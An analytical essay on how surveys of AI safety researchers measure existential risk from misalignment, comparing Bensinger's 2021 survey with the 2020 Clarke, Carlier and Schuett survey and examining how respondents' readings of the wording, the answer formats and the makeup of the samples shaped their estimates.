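The answer to question 2 rises from 5% to 60% to 95% as the problem gets harder, but only because of the table's assumption that every failure ends in disaster. The rise therefore doesn't show that question 2 is the better measure of difficulty.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates the "problem profile" from the "competence profile". The problem profile consists of technical facts that nobody controls, such as which kinds of training lead AI systems to scheme. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles that a civilization would cope with. It depends on safety research, on how well people can assess risk, and on whether they can hold back development when they need to. The overall chance of failure is an average over the problem profiles humanity might face. An answer to Question 2 is such an average, so it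 mixes the two profiles, as the totals of Forecasters A and B do.

In a cautious world, the hard but solvable problem, with its failure rates of 60% and 5%, can produce almost the same answers as the easy problem. If developers deploy only a quarter of the systems that fail, and a third of those deployed do irreversible damage, the answer to Question 2 is 5% and the answer to Question 1 is about 4.6%. In this case, a reader could not tell how hard alignment is even from both answers together.

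Reckless developers have the opposite effect, making a solved problem look like one that research can't solve. Suppose researchers are certain to find a reliable method at either level of effort, but the leading developer has a 50% chance of skipping it and causing a disaster. The answer to Question 1 is then 0%, and the answer to Question 2 is 50%.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger's essay, describes a version of this in which a company that fears losing to a competitor rushes to build superintelligence and never does the comparatively easy work of aligning it. The post gives a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and the methods that work on weaker systems carry over to superintelligence. A commenter objects that such failures are part of what makes alignment difficult, and that a charitable reading of Olah's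 scale already includes them.

The disagreement is partly about what "difficulty" means, but it affects what a survey can measure. If difficulty includes getting companies to use a solution, Question 2 comes closer to measuring it. The drawback is that difficulty would then change whenever a government passed a law or a competitor went bankrupt, even though the engineering stayed the same.

The risk of catastrophe can change a lot for such reasons. In an economic model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three laboratories have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if they race and a 5.8% chance if they follow a common rule, under the same technical assumptions. The 75% is an input taken from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, so the result is not evidence that the danger is that high. With an input of 25% instead, the common rule reduces the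 risk to 3.8%.

### What one question would have hidden

The natural reading of the questions is wrong overall, but the two together do give technical information that neither would give alone. Under the table's assumptions, the answer to Question 2 is the failure rate at actual effort, and the gap between the two answers is the failure rate at massive effort, so the pair gives two points on the curve of failure against effort. The gap is 1% for the easy problem and 90% for the nearly impossible one, although their answers to Question 1 are almost the same.

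Under the same assumptions, dividing the answer to Question 1 by the answer to Question 2 gives the share of losses that massive research would avert. This share is 80% for the easy problem, 92% for the solvable one and 5% for the nearly impossible one. Tian and Pearl call it the "probability of necessity", and epidemiologists use the same ratio to estimate how many cases of a disease an exposure caused.

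Even without the assumptions, the survey's means imply a rough limit of three quarters on that share. Losses that research would avert make up 30 points in total, so they can account for at most 30 of the 40 points of misalignment risk. This limit describes the group's average, not a typical member.

The benefit of asking both questions is clearest in individual responses. Among the people who answered 20% to Question 1, the answers to Question 2 included 20%, 40%, 50% and 90%. With Question 1 alone, these respondents would have appeared to agree. Their second answers imply probabilities of at least 0%, 20%, 30% and 70%, respectively, for misalignment losses that research would not avert.

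Question 2 alone would also have left out how much respondents expect more safety research to help. A person who answers 55% to Question 1 and 60% to Question 2 sees the same risk from misalignment as a person who answers 5% and 60%, but only the first expects more research to help much.

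## How did respondents' readings change their numbers?

Comments on Bensinger's survey show that respondents did not all interpret its two questions the same way. The gap between a respondent's two answers may reflect their views about AI, their reading of the wording, or both.

Bensinger published comments from 19 respondents next to their answers, after cutting remarks that only expressed uncertainty. Twelve of them gave a higher number for Question 2 than for Question 1, five gave a higher number for Question 1, and two gave the same number for both.

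These 19 people averaged 37% on Question 1 and 51% on Question 2, compared with 25% and 32% for the other 24 people who gave single numbers. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates commented more, and didn't know why. The commenters' answers to the two questions also differed more, by 14 points on average instead of 7, so the comments are better evidence about the wide gaps than about the typical one. Five of the six respondents whose answer to Question 2 was at least 25 points higher than their answer to Question 1 left comments, and those five account for half of the survey's mean gap.

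### Why the two answers differed

Three respondents thought researchers might find a solution that the people building AI might not use. One from FHI, who answered 10% to Question 1 and 12% to Question 2, gave this as the whole reason for the difference. More research would not avert a disaster that happened this way, so the possibility raises the answer to Question 2 but not to Question 1.

A respondent from CHAI or UC Berkeley, who answered 68% and 63%, counted the same kind of failure under Question 1. This respondent thought Note B implied that Question 1 covers cases in which some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care or apply it badly. If this respondent and the one from FHI each saw a 10% chance of disaster from an ignored solution, only the Berkeley respondent would include those 10 points in the answer to Question 1.

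Making AI systems safe may also make them less capable. A MIRI respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, worried that alignment might always reduce capability and that competition would then lead to disaster, presumably because developers who accepted less capable systems would lose to those who didn't. Someone who answered 25% and 30% was much less worried, reasoning that a civilization willing to pause everything for Note B's research project would also accept less competitive systems, which could remove most of the existential risk from AI. The gap between the MIRI respondent's two answers is eight times as wide, perhaps partly because the two respondents imagined different societies.

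The MIRI respondent gave two other reasons for the 40-point gap: developers might apply a solution poorly or not at all, and alignment might be impossible. The respondent didn't say how much of the gap each of the three reasons explained. Only impossibility is purely technical, because the other two reasons also depend on what developers do.

An Open Philanthropy respondent, who answered 15% and 50%, described one way success might be impossible. Human preferences could be so incoherent, and depend so much on how people arrive at them, that an AI system could only shape them into something arbitrary and then satisfy that. People who had reflected slightly differently would dislike the resulting world. The respondent counted this under Question 2 but doubted it was a central example. The doubt seems right, because if no better outcome was ever possible, the future is not worse than it could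 have been.

Respondents also disagreed about what technical research includes. Another person from Open Philanthropy answered 20% and 50%, and explained the gap by saying that deployment work is very important but is not technical research. The respondent who answered 20% and 90% considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient. If preventing a disaster takes both better research and better regulation, better research alone would not prevent it, so under Note B the disaster doesn't count toward Question 1.

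Others thought a massive research effort would help with much more than alignment. The respondent who answered 10% and 5% thought it could fix coordination failures, and might prevent problems such as nuclear war and climate change, even if the researchers could do only technical AI research. This respondent was much less sure of the 10% than of the 5%, because they didn't know how likely those problems were or how many of them research could fix. Someone who answered 73% and 70% also gave some weight to existential risks from AI that have technical solutions but are not about alignment.

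The remaining two people with a higher answer to Question 1 were both from MIRI, and both of their comments concerned what deployers intend. One, who answered 80% and 70%, said a lot depended on whether "wanted" refers to people's current values or to the values they would hold after reflection, but didn't say which way the answer would move. The other answered 98% and 96%, with the two-point difference representing the remote possibility that deployers deliberately rescue a small amount of value. In that case, the system would have done what they intended, but the future would still be far worse than full alignment could have made it.

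### Four respondents who gave a second number

Most commenters described a problem with the wording without saying how much it mattered. Four also said what they would have answered under another reading.

| Affiliation | Answers given | Answers under the other reading | Gap given | Gap under the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15% and 30% | about 30% and 30% | 15 points | about 0 |
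| FHI | 10% and 50% | 10% and 15% | 40 points | 5 points |
| FHI | 48% and 56% | 48% and 38% | 8 points | −10 points |
| MIRI | 98% and 96% | 98% and 85% | −2 points | −13 points |

The OpenAI respondent asked what Note B's ten thousand researchers do when they finish. The respondent answered 15% to Question 1 on the assumption that they spend 200 years on research and then hand over a blueprint, which the people building AGI may not follow. If the researchers carefully build the first AGI themselves, the respondent is much more optimistic about the outcome, and the answer to Question 1 rises to about the same as the answer to Question 2. It rises because Question 1 measures the losses that our world suffers and the comparison world avoids, and a safer comparison world avoids more of them.

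The FHI respondent who answered 10% and 50% was worried that Question 2 was too broad. If a close-to-optimal future requires advanced AI that broadly does what people want, the question also covers futures that fall short because nobody builds such AI, or because the AI people build is too weak to do what they want. Neither is misalignment in the usual sense. On the most plausible narrow reading, this person's answer to Question 2 was "more like 15%".

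The other FHI respondent answered 56%, taking AI systems "not doing" what deployers wanted to mean systems doing things that are systematically bad for the future. The literal meaning is different because some deployers may want things that are bad for the future, and a system that disobeyed them could improve it. On the literal reading, the respondent's answer was 38%.

The MIRI respondent thought there was a large chance that deployers would not care what their systems did. The respondent's answer of 96% included the resulting disasters as unintended, reasoning that even careless deployers expect something other than instant death. Without those cases, the answer would be more like 85%.

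These changes have a small effect on the survey as a whole. They lower the mean answer to Question 2 from 40.1% to 38.6% and raise the mean answer to Question 1 from 30.1% to 30.4%, which reduces the gap from 10 points to about 8. The effect is large for the four people, whose average gap goes from 15 points to −4.5. For the FHI respondent who answered 50%, the minimum probability of misalignment losses that massive research would not avert falls from 40% to 5%.

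These four people probably mentioned a second reading because it made a difference to them, so the other 39 people's answers may not move as much. But all four changes lower the answer to Question 2 relative to Question 1, and two more comments suggest the same direction without giving a number. The respondent who answered 60% and 80% said the answer to Question 1 might rise if "technical" research included philosophy and social science. A MIRI respondent who answered 50% and 70% had pictured research going "much better" but not Note B's ideal effort, and would presumably have given a higher answer to Question 1 for the full effort. The Berkeley respondent is an exception, because leaving ignored solutions out of Question 1 would lower this person's 68% and could turn a negative gap into a positive one.

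Michael Aird, a forum reader who tried to forecast the results before Bensinger published them, also recorded how his reading changed. His own answer to Question 1 rose from 2.5% to 4% when he read Note B, a relative increase of 60%.

Aird started from an earlier guess that transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if people built it. After allowing for the chance that it never arrives or that another catastrophe comes first, he put the total risk from AI at roughly 7%. His answer to question 1 had to be lower, because people could still misuse an aligned system no matter how much research they had done. Note B also made the question seem a bit odd to him, because he thought ten thousand capable researchers would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems were not technical. He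 expected them to turn to moral philosophy, political science and AI governance, and to do the same work under a technical label if someone told them to stick to technical work.

Changes of 11 to 35 points look less dramatic given how unsure respondents were in general. The Berkeley respondent said that a few more hours of thought, or a different mood, could easily move their answers by tens of percentage points. Another spent about three minutes on the survey. The respondent who gave ranges instead of single numbers called this a "conscientious semi-objection", because their probabilities were too unstable to report any other way. Averaging over 43 people partly cancels out this kind of random variation, but not the effect of a reading that several of them share.

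Some respondents may have relied on their earlier thinking rather than the wording of the questions. An OpenAI respondent, who answered 10% and 30%, mostly matched the two questions to similar ones they had been thinking about for years. The respondent who answered 10% and 5% said the 5% was partly anchored on things they had said a year or two earlier.

The survey also didn't specify whether people should report their own views or adjust them toward the views of others. Aird's 4% was an all-things-considered estimate, which gave weight to other people's opinions. The FHI respondent who answered 10% and 50% saw some perspectives that implied less than 10% and others that implied much more, and had no settled way to combine them. In the forum discussion, one reader was surprised by how widely the answers varied and suspected that all-things-considered estimates would vary less.

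### Did some people answer a conditional question?

Another reader of the results thought a few answers were very high and wondered whether some respondents had misread the questions despite Note B. Those respondents might have given the probability of a loss *if* humanity does too little research, and the probability of a loss *if* AI systems are misaligned. These are conditional probabilities, but respondents were asked for joint ones.

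The two readings can produce very different numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will do too little research, and a 60% chance of a drastic loss if so. The conditional answer is 60%, while the joint answer is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Question 1 also requires that more research would have averted the loss, so 30% is the most this person should answer.

If everyone held these beliefs and a tenth of them gave the conditional answer, the mean would be 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60%, or 33%. If a quarter did, it would be 37.5%. We can run the same calculation backward from the survey's actual mean if we assume that respondents who misread the question have the same beliefs as everyone else and each report double the correct number.

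| Share who gave a conditional answer | Mean, if the correct answer is 30% | Correct mean, if the survey's mean is 30.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30.1% |
| 10% (about 4 of 43 people) | 33% | 27.4% |
| 25% (about 11 of 43 people) | 37.5% | 24.1% |

The doubling comes from the 50% chance of too little research. If that chance were 80%, a misreader's answer would be only a quarter too high, and the correct mean would be 28.3% even if 25% of respondents misread the question. The chance depends on what "too little" means. Almost everyone would agree that humanity will do less than Note B's two million researcher-years of work. For someone who reads "too little" as less than that, the condition is nearly certain to hold, so stating it hardly changes the answer. The misreading matters more if "too little" means less than the problem turns out to require.

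Conditional answers would distort the results more for Question 2, because misalignment is much less certain than a shortfall of research. In the example of two forecasters with nearly the same total risk, Forecaster B put the overall chance of catastrophe at 11.2% but the chance given failed alignment at 80%. If one respondent like B gave the conditional answer instead of the overall one, the mean of 43 answers would rise by 1.6 points.

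Someone who replied to the suspicion knew at least one person working on long-term AI risk who assigned probabilities that high to the questions as Bensinger had asked them. They didn't know whether this person had taken the survey, but expected that the people who gave the high answers meant them. That makes the high answers believable, but any particular respondent could still have misread the questions.

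The comments also give the reply some support. Bensinger published comments from five of the nine people who answered 60% or more to Question 1, and none of the five describes a conditional reading. The MIRI respondent who answered 98% and 96% discussed possible worlds in which one question's outcome occurs without the other's, which only makes sense for joint probabilities.

The other four left no explanation. Even if all four gave conditional answers twice as high as they should have been, the corrected means would be 26.3% and 36.1%, and the medians would still be 20% and 30%. But this check can't identify people who misread the question and gave lower estimates, such as someone who reported a conditional 20% when the joint answer was 10%.

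Psychologists have studied similar mistakes, but their results don't directly show how common this one was. *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* reports that one of participants' two main errors was to confuse a conditional probability with a joint one. When asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer, some participants gave the proportion of all women who had both a positive mammogram and breast cancer. This error is the reverse of the one the reader suspected.

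*Understanding Conditionals in the East* describes an experiment in which about 15% of participants likewise gave a joint probability for an "if" statement. That rate falls between the two shares in the table, but it is weak support for either, because the direction differs and because such answers appeared with artificial problems about randomly chosen objects and disappeared with everyday statements, such as ones about global warming. Studies of the opposite mistake seem to be rarer. According to *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, most psychological studies of joint probabilities ask only which of two events is more probable, so participants never have to give a number.

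*The Probabilities of Unique Events* asked 39 participants for the probabilities of two one-off events and of both happening together. On 56% of trials, the estimates could not all be right at once. The rate was 62% when participants estimated the combination first and 51% when they estimated it last. Bensinger's survey asked for two combinations and none of their parts, which is closer to the harder, combination-first version. AI researchers may be more practiced with probabilities than these participants were, but nobody can check their answers for this kind of error without their estimates of the parts.

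Bensinger asked four colleagues for feedback on the phrasing before he sent out the survey. AI Impacts, a research group that repeatedly surveys AI researchers, uses a test that would be more likely to reveal a conditional reading. According to its *FAQ*, the group has people take a draft of its survey while saying aloud what they think each question means. It also asks about some topics in several wordings, because it found in earlier surveys that framing affected the answers.

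### How large is a drastic loss?

Both questions are about a future that is "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. One reader of the results was unsure whether this meant losing a large fraction of the future's value or a large absolute amount. A future that is 99.9% as good as possible loses only a small fraction of its potential value, but if that value is astronomically large, the lost 0.1% is too.

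Bensinger had meant a large fraction. As he understood it, humanity loses hundreds of thousands of stars for each day it delays settling the universe, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. If the question were about the absolute amount, almost any mistake would be a drastic loss and nearly everyone should answer close to 100%. No respondents reported being confused about this, but Bensinger acknowledged that someone could misread the phrase without noticing that it had another meaning.

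People disagreed more about how large the fraction must be, and Ord's threshold was much higher than Bensinger's 10%. A reader argued that some people concerned with the long-term future would consider 90% of the possible value "basically an existential win". Bensinger agreed that it would be a win, because humanity would have survived some large dangers, but thought it would also be an existential catastrophe. He had more often needed to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than from a 90% loss.

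Aird replied that people in the effective altruism movement probably take the term to mean losing the vast majority of humanity's potential. Bensinger then checked how the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition had inspired the survey's wording, used the term in 2012. Bostrom's categories include "flawed realization", in which humanity develops advanced technology but achieves only a small fraction of what it could have. Bensinger concluded that Bostrom's usage was close to Ord's. He still preferred his own definition but thought leaving it out of the survey was perhaps for the best, because without it respondents' thresholds were probably closer to Ord's.

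For someone who expects mediocre futures, the threshold for how much lost value counts can more than double the answer. Suppose a respondent gives a 15% chance that misaligned AI destroys almost all of the future's value, and another 20% chance that it leaves a future with 60% of the possible value. Their answer to Question 2 is 35% if a 10% loss counts, but 15% if the loss has to be 90%.

At least one respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found "drastically less" confusing because it could describe either a destroyed world or a wonderful future that might have been far better still. They tried to compromise between the two readings. Their answer would have been lower if they had counted only destroyed worlds, and higher if they had fully counted the wonderful futures.

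An FHI respondent who answered 50% to both questions may also have been thinking partly of mediocre futures. One danger they mentioned was a "happiness drug" that everyone ends up taking, which might leave humanity content to live as monks. It isn't clear that this would be a drastic loss, or that the AI systems behind it would have done anything their deployers didn't intend.

### More research in an otherwise unchanged world

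The respondent who split the difference also raised a problem with Note B, which asks people to imagine the additional research with nothing else changed. A world that makes a tremendous effort on technical AI safety would probably also put far more work into governance and ethics, and the respondent didn't know how to treat this.

People find this hard in other surveys too. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines what happens when researchers change one fact about an imaginary situation and want respondents to keep everything else the same. Respondents who read that a country is a democracy, for example, also become more likely to think it is in Europe. Dafoe and colleagues favor the explanation that people adjust their beliefs about anything that tends to go with the new fact in the real world. A respondent who hears about a huge safety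 effort and infers better governance is doing the same thing.

They also tested three ways to prevent this. Asking people to consider the situation in the abstract did not work. Spelling out background details worked only for those details and others closely related to them. Adding a chance event to the story to explain why the fact is true tended to help with all background beliefs.

Note B partly provides such a story, since brain emulation is an outside reason for having so many researchers. But the note first describes a world "where we put a huge civilizational effort" into safety, which sounds like the choice of a careful society. The respondent who answered 25% and 30% clearly read it that way, and expected the same society to accept less competitive AI systems.

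How much this inference changes an answer depends on what could keep research from leading to a good outcome. In Forecaster A's low-effort world, where developers release 90% of failed systems, the chance of catastrophe is 22.5%. More research alone lowers it to 4.5%, and more research with more careful developers lowers it to 2%. The avertable loss is therefore 18 percentage points on the first reading and 20.5 on the second, a minor difference.

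The difference is much larger in the example where the leading developer has a 50% chance of skipping a reliable method and causing a disaster. A respondent who assumes the developer's behavior stays the same should answer 0% to Question 1, while one who assumes that such a safety-minded society would also make the developer use the method should answer 50%.

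## What happened when a similar survey took safety work away?

Nine months before Bensinger's survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran one that asked people to imagine less work on AI safety instead of more. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Their summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, names twelve organizations among the recipients. Bensinger later surveyed four of these: MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. The other eight included Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal, and CSET, a security policy center at Georgetown University.

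Clarke and his colleagues mainly wanted to know which routes to disaster researchers found most likely, so in their main questions they assumed a catastrophe and asked about its cause. They also asked in three ways for the overall probability of a catastrophe. The summary leaves out those estimates, but Clarke posted them in the forum discussion of Bensinger's results.

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean | Median |
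|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| At any time, with no further work from one community | 32% | 25% |

The individual estimates behind these averages ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about the unpublished full paper.

### What the respondents were estimating

The organizers took their definition of an existential catastrophe from Bostrom: either intelligent life that began on Earth dies out early, or it permanently loses a drastic share of what it could have achieved. A catastrophe was "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covers disasters that AI causes directly, wars that would not have happened without AI, and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and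 drastically short of what they could have achieved.

One reader pointed out that the definition even includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, if humanity could have built one by then. The organizers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. A respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another reader objected that the question combined two dangers that need opposite remedies, too much AI and too little.

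The 50-year question covers the same catastrophe, but only if it happens by about 2070, so its answer can't be higher than the answer with no deadline. On average, respondents put about half of the total risk in those 50 years.

The last question kept the same event but asked respondents to imagine that AI safety and governance would receive no further work or investment from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, and "rationality" here refers to the community around LessWrong. Respondents were to assume that everything else important was unchanged, including people's beliefs about how serious and tractable AI risk is.

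That last instruction is useful because respondents told that a whole community has stopped working on a problem might infer that the problem turned out to be minor or hopeless. Dafoe and colleagues found that spelling out background details controls what respondents assume only about those details and closely related ones. So a respondent could still have imagined, for example, that AI companies in this world were more careless.

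### Why the same respondents matter

The mean estimate rose from 23% to 32% on the assumption that the community would do no future work. This comparison tests how a condition changes an estimate more directly than Bensinger's pair of questions does, because the respondents and the event stay the same and only the amount of work changes. Bensinger's questions were about losses with different causes, so the gap between the answers also depends on what a respondent counts as misalignment.

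As with Bensinger's two questions, the subtraction cancels out much of the effect of a respondent being unusually gloomy or having an unusually low threshold for a "drastic" loss.

The difference of nine percentage points is how much risk respondents, on average, expected the community's future work to avert, and it is 28% of the risk they expected without that work. Many respondents probably belonged to the community, so they were estimating the value of their own careers and had a motive to find it large. Some may also have felt that the answer without safety work simply ought to be higher.

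The median rose by 15 points, from 10% to 25%, which makes the work look far more effective. Five invented respondents show how the median can move more than the mean:

| Respondent | With the work | Without the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 5% | +3 |
| Second | 5% | 12% | +7 |
| Third | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| Fourth | 28% | 43% | +15 |
| Fifth | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| **Mean** | 23% | 32% | +9 |
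| **Median** | 10% | 25% | +15 |

The mean reflects all five changes, including the small ones at either end. Those are small because the first respondent sees little danger in either world and the fifth expects the work to fail most of the time. High estimates like the fifth respondent's raise both means. The median depends only on the middle respondent, who in this example thinks the work matters a great deal.

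The real answers may have had a different pattern, and the medians are only weak evidence of what it was. If all 75 people answered both questions, at least 38 of them gave 10% or less with the work, and at least 38 gave 25% or more without it. Only one person has to be in both groups. The medians therefore don't show that a typical respondent expected the risk to be two and a half times as high without the work.

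### What the no-work estimate leaves mixed together

The nine-point rise does not measure how hard alignment is, partly because the condition removes only one community's work. Engineers at AI companies, academics and regulators with no ties to the community keep working, and everything the community had finished by August 2020 remains available. Astral Codex Ten describes the 25% median as the risk "if we don't make a directed effort to prevent it", a more drastic condition that removes everyone's effort. Someone who expects companies to solve the problem for commercial reasons could give a low answer to the survey's question and a high one to this paraphrase.

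The condition also removes work on governance. Suppose someone thinks alignment will fail 30% of the time with or without the community, but that the community's policy work reduces the chance of a developer deploying a failed system from 80% to 50%. If society contains the harm half the time, removing the community's work raises this person's estimate of the risk from 7.5% to 12%, even though the technical research made no difference.

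The risk estimates with and without the community's safety work both include deployment and society's response, so this question would also make it hard to tell apart Forecasters A and B, who gave nearly the same overall risk but held very different views of the technical problem. If losing the community's work made low effort certain, A's estimate would rise from 11.9% to 17.5% and B's from 11.2% to 16%.

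A survey could avoid this by asking how likely it is, in each world, that alignment *fails* before anyone decides whether to deploy the system, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked only about catastrophe.

### A broader question with a lower answer

The 2020 survey's averages were much lower than those for Question 2 in Bensinger's survey, which is puzzling because the 2020 definition is broader. Question 2 counts only losses due to misalignment. The 2020 definition includes those losses, since humanity could avoid them by not building the systems, and it also includes misuse and war. A consistent person should therefore give at least as high an answer to the 2020 question.

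| | 2020 survey | 2021 survey, Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 75 of 135 | 44 of about 117 |
| Event | Any existential catastrophe due to AI | Drastic loss of value due to misalignment |
| How people answered | Chose from a list of 33 probabilities | Typed in a probability |
| MIRI staff among those who named an affiliation | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |
| Median | 10% | 30% |

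Question 1 covers only the losses that massive technical research would avert, but its mean was 30%, higher than the 2020 question's 23%. Subtracting it from the 2020 total to find the risk that would remain after massive research would give an impossible probability of −7%.

The gap is even wider for misalignment alone. Assuming a catastrophe happens, the median respondent to the 2020 survey's main questions gave a combined 50% to three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control or steer the future away from what people care about. Half of the 23% mean for overall risk is about 12%, less than a third of the mean for Question 2. This figure is rough, because respondents with high overall estimates may have attributed more of the risk to misalignment. Even if they had attributed all of it to misalignment, the mean would be no higher than 23%.

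Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 17-point difference between the two means. If the answers had been as spread out as possible, with everyone saying either 0% or 100%, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance difference, would be about 9 points. The actual difference is almost twice that, and the real answers were less spread out, so the true standard error was smaller.

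### Who answered

Clarke pointed to MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's sample, which was 19% of the people who named an affiliation, compared with 2% in 2020. MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than other respondents, so this must explain part of the difference. Without the five known MIRI respondents, the mean for Question 2 falls from 40% to 35%. Some of the 17 people who left the field blank may also have worked at MIRI. Excluding all of them as well lowers the mean to 28% and gives a median of 26%. MIRI can therefore account for between 5 and 12 points of the 17-point difference in the means, but for much less of the difference in the medians.

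Bensinger had expected the other differences between the samples to matter more than MIRI. The 2020 list left out OpenAI and DeepMind and added many smaller groups, including several that did not focus mainly on advanced AI. Its organizers looked for people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI, while Bensinger looked for people who researched long-term AI topics. He guessed that his sample had more alignment researchers who had never thought much about forecasting the risk, and that the 2020 sample had more people from fields such as biosecurity who had once worked out a careful estimate.

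Some of these differences should have shifted the results in the opposite direction. OpenAI's respondents gave low answers to Question 2 in 2021, about 21% on average, so leaving the company out of the 2020 survey should have raised that survey's mean. If the choice of organizations explains the gap, either the added groups gave low estimates or different people replied from the groups that received both surveys.

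Comparing the same organizations in both years would be a useful check, but the published 2020 summary doesn't give averages by organization. In 2021, the 16 respondents from FHI, Open Philanthropy and CHAI or UC Berkeley averaged 30% on Question 2, seven points above the 2020 mean for all respondents.

A larger share of governance researchers in 2020 may not explain the lower total. Governance researchers gave lower answers than technical researchers in Bensinger's survey, but Astral Codex Ten reports that people in government and policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse than people on the technical side. Question 2 leaves out those dangers and the 2020 question counts them, so this difference in outlook should lower the answers to Question 2 more than the answers to the 2020 question.

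The response rates don't solve the puzzle either, although the sample could have been more skewed in 2021, when 38% responded, than in 2020, when 56% did. Bensinger would have needed about 22 more replies to reach 56%, and if all of them had been 0%, the mean for Question 2 would still have been above 26%.

### The list of answers

Respondents in 2020 chose the closest of 33 probabilities, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that so many fine distinctions at the low end give people the impression that low answers are normal. The low options also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll three pages to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order had much effect.

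The organizers used a list because an adviser had told them that people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to type in a number. A list makes it easier to answer 0.01%, but it also makes 20% the middle option, and someone without a settled view may take the middle option as a hint about what most people think. Many respondents lacked a settled view. When the organizers asked how confident people were in their estimates for the different scenarios, the median answer was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

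The answer format can greatly change the probabilities that members of the public give. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022, also asked the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

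It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI safety researchers. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of the institute's staff thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's experts, most of whom already held considered views. The reader who had raised the issue replied that even a much smaller effect than the public's could change the experts' estimates a great deal. The experiment also changed the format and the examples at the same time, and readers disagreed about which mattered more.

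If respondents used the same list for both estimates, a list that lowers answers would have lowered both, so it does little to explain the effect of the no-work condition.

### The wording and the person asking

Clarke thought Bensinger's phrase "drastically less" was meant to describe much the same loss as "existential catastrophe" but made it sound more likely. He also suspected that some people in 2020 had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, because respondents often skip clarifications. Anyone who did would have left out futures in which humanity survives but keeps little of its potential, which would lower the 2020 figures. Nobody knows how many people misread the term this way.

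A reader commenting on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* suspected that some of Bensinger's respondents gave conditional answers, taking the cause named in the question as given. If they did, that would also help to explain the gap, because it could raise the 2021 figures without raising those from the 2020 question about catastrophe at any time, which names no cause.

Bensinger suggested that his known views and the forum argument before the survey had influenced the answers. He removed respondents' names from the spreadsheet before publishing it, so at least some of them must have known he would see who had said what. Clarke found this explanation plausible. Aird, who had tried to forecast the results, was less convinced and would not have predicted such a large effect.

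There may have been social pressure in the other direction in 2020. One participant in that survey remembered feeling odd about giving 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. The participant gave their real estimates anyway, but others may have lowered theirs.

Bensinger thought such pressure was one reason the estimates people had published under their own names were lower than those in his survey. Aird answered that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one from 2020, also produced lower figures than Bensinger's. Anonymity alone therefore doesn't explain why the 2021 estimates were so high.

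### Separating the wording from the sample

Clarke concluded that several of these causes had probably combined, which seems right. MIRI's share is the only one whose effect can be estimated from the published numbers, and it leaves at least 5 of the 17 points unexplained. The rest could be due to the other respondents, the list of answers, the wording or the person asking. All of these changed between the surveys, so comparing the two totals can't separate their effects or establish that "drastically less" produces higher estimates than "existential catastrophe".

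The 2020 comparison between a world with the community's work and one without it avoids this problem because the same people answered both questions. However, people may adjust their second answer to fit their first. Organizers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning each person one version of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, describes this method. Half of the participants estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which it would do so with a given probability. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

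Someone could investigate the puzzle in the same way with four versions of one survey, pairing each of the two wordings with each of the two answer formats. With 75 respondents, about 37 would get each wording and about 37 each format. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for each comparison would be about 7 points. The survey could probably detect an effect as large as the whole 17-point gap, but it would easily miss one of 5 points.

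## Have later surveys asked about difficulty apart from outcome?

Mostly they have not. Surveys since 2021 have kept asking how likely a catastrophe is, and no published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask AI safety researchers how likely alignment is to fail at a stated level of effort. The closest question is from AI Impacts, which asks how hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI, but few of the respondents work on safety.

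### The 2026 Summit survey

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed its attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

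These are unconditional estimates of an outcome. The question didn't mention AI, so an answer could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One attendee said most of their probability came from the wider effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Most of the others presumably had AI in mind, but we can't tell from their answers how much of the risk they attributed to AI, or to misalignment in particular.

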